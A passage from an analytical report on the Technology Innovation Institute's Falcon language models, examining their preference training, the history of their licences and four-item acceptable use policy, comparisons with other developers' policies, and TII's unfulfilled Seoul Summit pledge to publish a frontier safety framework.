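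The claim is plausible because the 2023 models had so little tuning that almost any deliberate effort would have improved on them, though a model that improves from such a low starting point can still be easy to misuse. More training doesn't automatically make a model safer either, since the effect depends on what the model learns from the new examples. Özcan and colleagues noted that people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

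A fair test would give Falcon 3 and an earlier Falcon instruct model the same harmful requests and count how often each model helped. It would also include innocent requests that look similar, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To test for bias, a tester could change only the name or sex in a question and compare the answers. TII could run these tests quickly on models as small as Falcon 3.

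### Preference training in the Arabic models

After supervised fine-tuning, TII trained Falcon-H1-Arabic with DPO, a second stage that the 2023 cards don't mention. In DPO, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Training then makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, while keeping the model fairly close to the version it started from. DPO has much the same purpose as RLHF but doesn't require a separate model to predict people's ratings.

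The effect of DPO depends on the pairs of answers used in training. Pairs that favor a refusal over instructions for forging a prescription make a model more cautious, while pairs that favor a short answer over a rambling one change its style. TII's stated aims were mostly of the second kind. It wanted to improve conversation quality and stop the models from drifting off topic or neglecting earlier parts of a long exchange. It also listed "alignment" as an aim but did not explain what the models should align with.

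TII watched for the loss of reasoning ability and factual accuracy as a side effect of this work, but did not mention checking for the loss of safe behaviour. However, it described the fine-tuning data only by type, and a collection of "high-quality Arabic instructions" could include thousands of refusals. The lack of any reported safety training is therefore weaker evidence that there was none than it is for the 7B model of 2023.

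The article partly supports Hacid's claim to Rest of World that TII trains its models on human feedback. DPO trains a model on preferences, but these needn't be human, since developers can also have another AI model choose the better answer. TII didn't specify who or what chose the better answers for its models.

Falcon-Emirati inherited this training as a fine-tuned version of Falcon-H1-Arabic, but the fine-tuning may have weakened it. Training on harmless material, such as the Emirati material that Al Bayan described, can accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model that learned to refuse a request in formal Arabic may also comply when someone makes the same request in dialect. To find out, TII would have to test both models on the same requests in Emirati and standard Arabic.

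## The acceptable use policy and TII's other written commitments

A licence is meant to bind the user, unlike a warning in a model card, which is advice. TII has rewritten Falcon's licence several times since May 2023. It has changed the rules on payment and hosting but kept the same four forbidden uses since first listing them in September 2023.

### From royalties to forbidden uses

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) wrote the first licence for six models, including Falcon 7B and 40B and their instruct versions. A company had to apply to TII for permission to earn money from one of them. Once its yearly revenue from the model passed $1 million, it owed TII a royalty of 10% on the excess, unless TII set another rate. The licence did not list forbidden uses and left misuse to the general law.

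TII replaced these terms with Apache 2.0 on 31 May 2023. In its announcement, published as AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute’s Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023), TII cited global demand for "inclusive access to AI". The change also ended the application process, through which TII would have learned who was building businesses on Falcon. In the card for Falcon-7B, TII promised commercial use "without any royalties or restrictions". TII also lists harmful use as out of scope in the same card, which is consistent with that promise only because the label doesn't restrict anyone.

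TII's *Falcon Models* catalogue lists Falcon 7B under Apache 2.0 but makes downloads of Falcon 40B subject to the acceptable use policy. The condition on Falcon 40B is probably a mistake, since TII wrote its policies for later models. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so TII can't add conditions to copies it has already released under that license.

| Licence | Models | Forbidden uses | Payment | TII's permission |
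|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII Falcon LLM License 1.0 (May 2023) | Six early models, including 7B and 40B | None listed | By default, 10% of yearly revenue above $1 million | Needed for commercial use |
| Apache 2.0 (from the end of May 2023) | 7B, 40B | None | None | Not needed |
| Falcon 180B TII License (September 2023) | 180B | Four | None, except possibly for hosts | Needed for hosting |
| Separate licences for Falcon 2 (May 2024) and Falcon Mamba (August 2024); TII Falcon License (December 2024) | Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba, Falcon 3; probably H1 and H1R | The same four | None | Not needed |

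The last row is marked "probably" because TII has been careless with licence names. TII put Falcon-H1 under a "Falcon-LLM License", and the technology news site The Decoder reported the same name for H1R's licence. The May 2023 royalty licence has almost the same name, but it expressly covered only the six early models. TII's *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* page on Hugging Face also uses the "Falcon-LLM License" label, and Falcon 3's terms are those of December 2024, which TII wrote to cover any model it chose to attach them to. The H1 models therefore probably come under the December 2024 licence and its four bans.

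The terms for the October 2026 models are less certain. Falcon-Emirati is a fine-tuned version of Falcon-H1-Arabic. An outside developer who fine-tuned that model would probably have to keep TII's restrictions, but TII would not. As a user explained in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, an owner needs no licence for its own model and can release the next one on any terms.

### The four bans

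Under the Technology Innovation Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), users of Falcon 180B agree not to use the model to:

- break any applicable law;
- exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or try to;
- produce or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

The bans reappear word for word in the Technology Innovation Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 and in the later policies for Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3.

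The ban on illegal use covers most of the harmful uses that the policy prohibits. Fraud and child sexual abuse material are crimes nearly everywhere, so TII had little need to list them separately. But the ban doesn't cover harmful uses that are legal. A government that may lawfully read its citizens' messages could use Falcon to sort them without breaching it, and a company could use a biased model to rank job applicants wherever the law allows it.

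TII worded some of its other bans loosely. Taken literally, the ban on harming "living beings in any way" would stop a pest-control firm from using Falcon to plan its rounds. "Disparage" could cover a harsh restaurant review, although the words "otherwise harass" suggest that TII meant something more hostile. The rule on false information is much narrower, because it applies only if the user intends harm. Someone who fills a website with invented cancer cures to attract advertising may not intend any, and would then breach the policy only if the site was illegal.

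### How the Falcon 180B licence works

The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023) adds conditions to the Apache 2.0 license. Clause 5.1 requires users to follow the acceptable use policy at all times and to ensure that anyone using the model on their behalf does too. Clause 5.2 extends the policy's bans to the model's output. Someone who used Falcon 180B to write thousands of abusive messages and then trained a separate harassment bot on them would breach the license, even though the bot contained none of Falcon's weights.

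Clause 5.3 lets TII change the acceptable use policy, which the licence defines as whichever version is currently on TII's website. A new ban would therefore bind people who had downloaded the model years earlier, which partly supports Hacid's remark that TII could change its terms if safety problems appeared. Users have to check the page themselves, and TII doesn't have to notify them or give them time to adjust. The published policies still have their original dates and the same four bans, so there is no sign that TII has used this power.

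Clause 4.1(a) requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the bans as enforceable terms in their own agreement with the recipient, so that the bans apply to every copy. Clause 4.1(b) is meant to do the same for the hosting rules, but it refers to section 8, which is about trademarks, instead of section 9, which contains the hosting rules.

Section 9 requires TII's permission for "Hosting Use", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune the model through an API (a way for one company's software to send requests to another's). A finished app that runs the model in the background doesn't count as Hosting Use. TII can set separate terms for hosts, including a fee.

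The hosting clause, section 9, doesn't mention safety, but TII could have used it to refuse hosts that had no way of catching abuse, since it may ask applicants for information. Most people would have had to go through a host because few had the hardware to run the model themselves. TII left the whole section out of its *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024) and the two licences that followed.

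None of TII's own licences lets it monitor users, requires them to report misuse, or ends a user's rights for misuse. The copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The only stated way to lose any right is to sue over patents in the model, which ends the user's patent licence. TII could still argue in court that a scammer had broken the conditions of the copyright licence, but it would have to find the scammer first, and the licence doesn't specify which country's law applies.

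TII has far more control over its mobile app than over its open-weight models, which it can't take back once released. Under the app's terms, in force since 3 November 2025, TII can suspend an account without notice if it believes that the user broke the rules or poses a risk, and disputes go to the courts of the United Arab Emirates. The terms also list more bans than the four short ones for the models, including bans on content that promotes terrorism, self-harm or discrimination, and on attempts to bypass safety systems.

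### A firm that builds on Falcon 180B

If a small firm fine-tunes Falcon 180B on consumer law and sells an app that drafts complaint letters, it owes TII no royalty, but it must credit TII in any public statement about its model. It doesn't need TII's permission for the app, because its customers use a finished product.

It is less clear whether the four bans bind those customers. The firm must pass the bans on when it distributes the model, but if the app runs on the firm's servers, customers receive only letters, not the model. In its May 2023 licence, TII settled this for non-commercial users by counting any access for outsiders as distribution, but it left that sentence out of the 180B licence. A cautious firm would put the bans in its customer terms anyway.

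The firm then opens an API so that other companies can send their own text to its model. This is hosting, so the firm needs TII's permission. If TII refuses, the firm can keep selling the app but has to drop the API or rebuild it on another model, such as Falcon 2.

Finally, if TII added a ban on legal advice to its policy, the app might be in breach from that day, although the firm had changed nothing. The firm could withdraw the app, ask TII for an exception, or carry on and risk a lawsuit. A user in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* complained that TII could end a successful business this way by adding one line, and thought this worse than the first licence, which required royalties. The complaint is reasonable. TII needs to be able to act quickly if someone discovers a dangerous use, but clause 5.3 isn't limited to safety, and it most affects firms that take licences seriously.

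The bans can also become hard to find when another company distributes a model. NVIDIA's *falcon3-7b-instruct* page includes the credit TII requires, but it places use of the model under NVIDIA's own licence and mentions TII's licence only as additional information. A user would have to open TII's licence and then the separate policy to find the four bans.

### How the terms compare with other developers'

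In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 Stanford study of 30 developers, Klyman counted TII's policy among the "fairly minimal" ones. He contrasted it with the policy of Stability AI, which also publishes weights but lists more than 45 forbidden uses.

TII's policy doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. Klyman found explicit bans on weapons-related content at six of the 30 developers, including Meta and Mistral, and limits on surveillance at five, so most had neither. The omission is more noticeable at TII, given Al Bannai's ties to Abu Dhabi's defence group and TII's own work on directed energy, but there is no evidence that TII left weapons out for either reason. A ban wouldn't have restricted TII itself, since an owner isn't bound by the licence it gives to others. A lawyer could argue that the ban on harming living beings already covers weapons, but an arms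 maker is unlikely to read it that way.

Klyman cautions that a short policy isn't necessarily a weak one. A detailed list is also useful for training, however. He notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 through RLHF closely match the uses its licence forbids. TII reported no comparable training for Falcon's instruct models, and its four general bans would have given engineers little guidance for it.

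Short rules have an advantage for safety researchers. Klyman cites a finding by Longpre and colleagues that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its acceptable use policy, a gap that discourages people from probing models for faults. TII's bans mostly depend on the user's intent. A researcher who gets Falcon to write a false story about a politician, only to test whether it will, probably doesn't break them.

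In Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), Alek Tarkowski called limits on use, such as the bans in the 180B licence, a vital innovation in licensing that addresses some of AI's risks, though some advocates of open source reject any such limits. But he considered the licence's hosting clause anti-competitive. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was offering it to customers, apparently without being subject to the clause. He thought the clause could protect Amazon from rival hosts, though he acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership.

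Tarkowski also objected to TII's use of the word "open", because the open-source standard doesn't allow restrictions on use or hosting. Dropping the hosting clause didn't solve this, because the four bans alone violate the standard. The OSAI Index's *Falcon* entry describes Falcon-H1's licence as "not an open license", but Aletihad presented H1R as an open-source model. The label weakens safety in practice, because a developer who believes it has no reason to look for forbidden uses.

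### Whether the bans change behaviour

Klyman doubts that developers of open models can enforce their policies. When he wrote, no court had tested the restrictions in the best-known family of licences that limit how a model is used, and few people were paid to enforce them. He considers strict enforcement nearly impossible when a model runs on the user's own machine.

He nevertheless expects the bans to have some effect, because most users aren't bad actors and companies tend to avoid legal risk. A bank's lawyers, for example, will read the licence before the bank builds anything on Falcon. The policy can therefore discourage careless or borderline uses by identifiable firms, but it does almost nothing about deliberate crime, since a scammer won't read the licence. Even this modest effect depends on clear rules, and "living beings" is too vague for a drone manufacturer to know which uses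 are banned.

A model card has even less force. Klyman explains that cards aren't enforceable contracts and that licences generally don't refer to them. TII's card for Falcon 180B listed production use without a risk assessment as out of scope, but the licence required no assessment and made users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. A hospital that deployed the model without assessing the risks would be ignoring TII's advice but not breaching the licence. Klyman suggests that licences forbid whatever the card puts out of scope.

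For Falcon 7B and 40B, which are under Apache 2.0, only the model cards give guidance on use. Falcon 7B's popularity on Hugging Face suggests that a large share of Falcon's users have never had to agree to the acceptable use policy's four bans.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the day Aaraj became its chief executive, TII made a broader promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments had secured for a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists TII among the 16 original signatories. It also quotes Aaraj as saying that developers must keep "trustworthiness and safety at the core" of the technology and that TII was committed to making its language models open source.

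According to AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the developer would keep its models below them, and give specific examples. If a developer couldn't reduce the risk enough, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also agreed to internal and external red-teaming for severe threats and to public reporting of their models' limitations.

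TII missed the deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list still showed TII, Mistral and Zhipu among six signatories without a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published frameworks, including G42, which is also based in Abu Dhabi.

TII could reply that it had no models for a framework to cover. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined there as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. By TII's own account, Falcon 180B ranked behind GPT-4 when it came out. When TII signed, its newest model was the much smaller Falcon 2, which it compared with small models from Meta and Google. So the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous has probably never applied to any Falcon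 model.

This is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework. The UK government announced that the companies would each publish one, and a signatory with no frontier model has promised very little unless it explains how it would recognise such a model. METR offers an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. TII could write a few pages stating that its current models fall well short of the thresholds and naming the tests that would show if a model no longer did. That would also settle when TII would keep a Falcon model closed, which Hacid and Al Bannai left open in their interviews.
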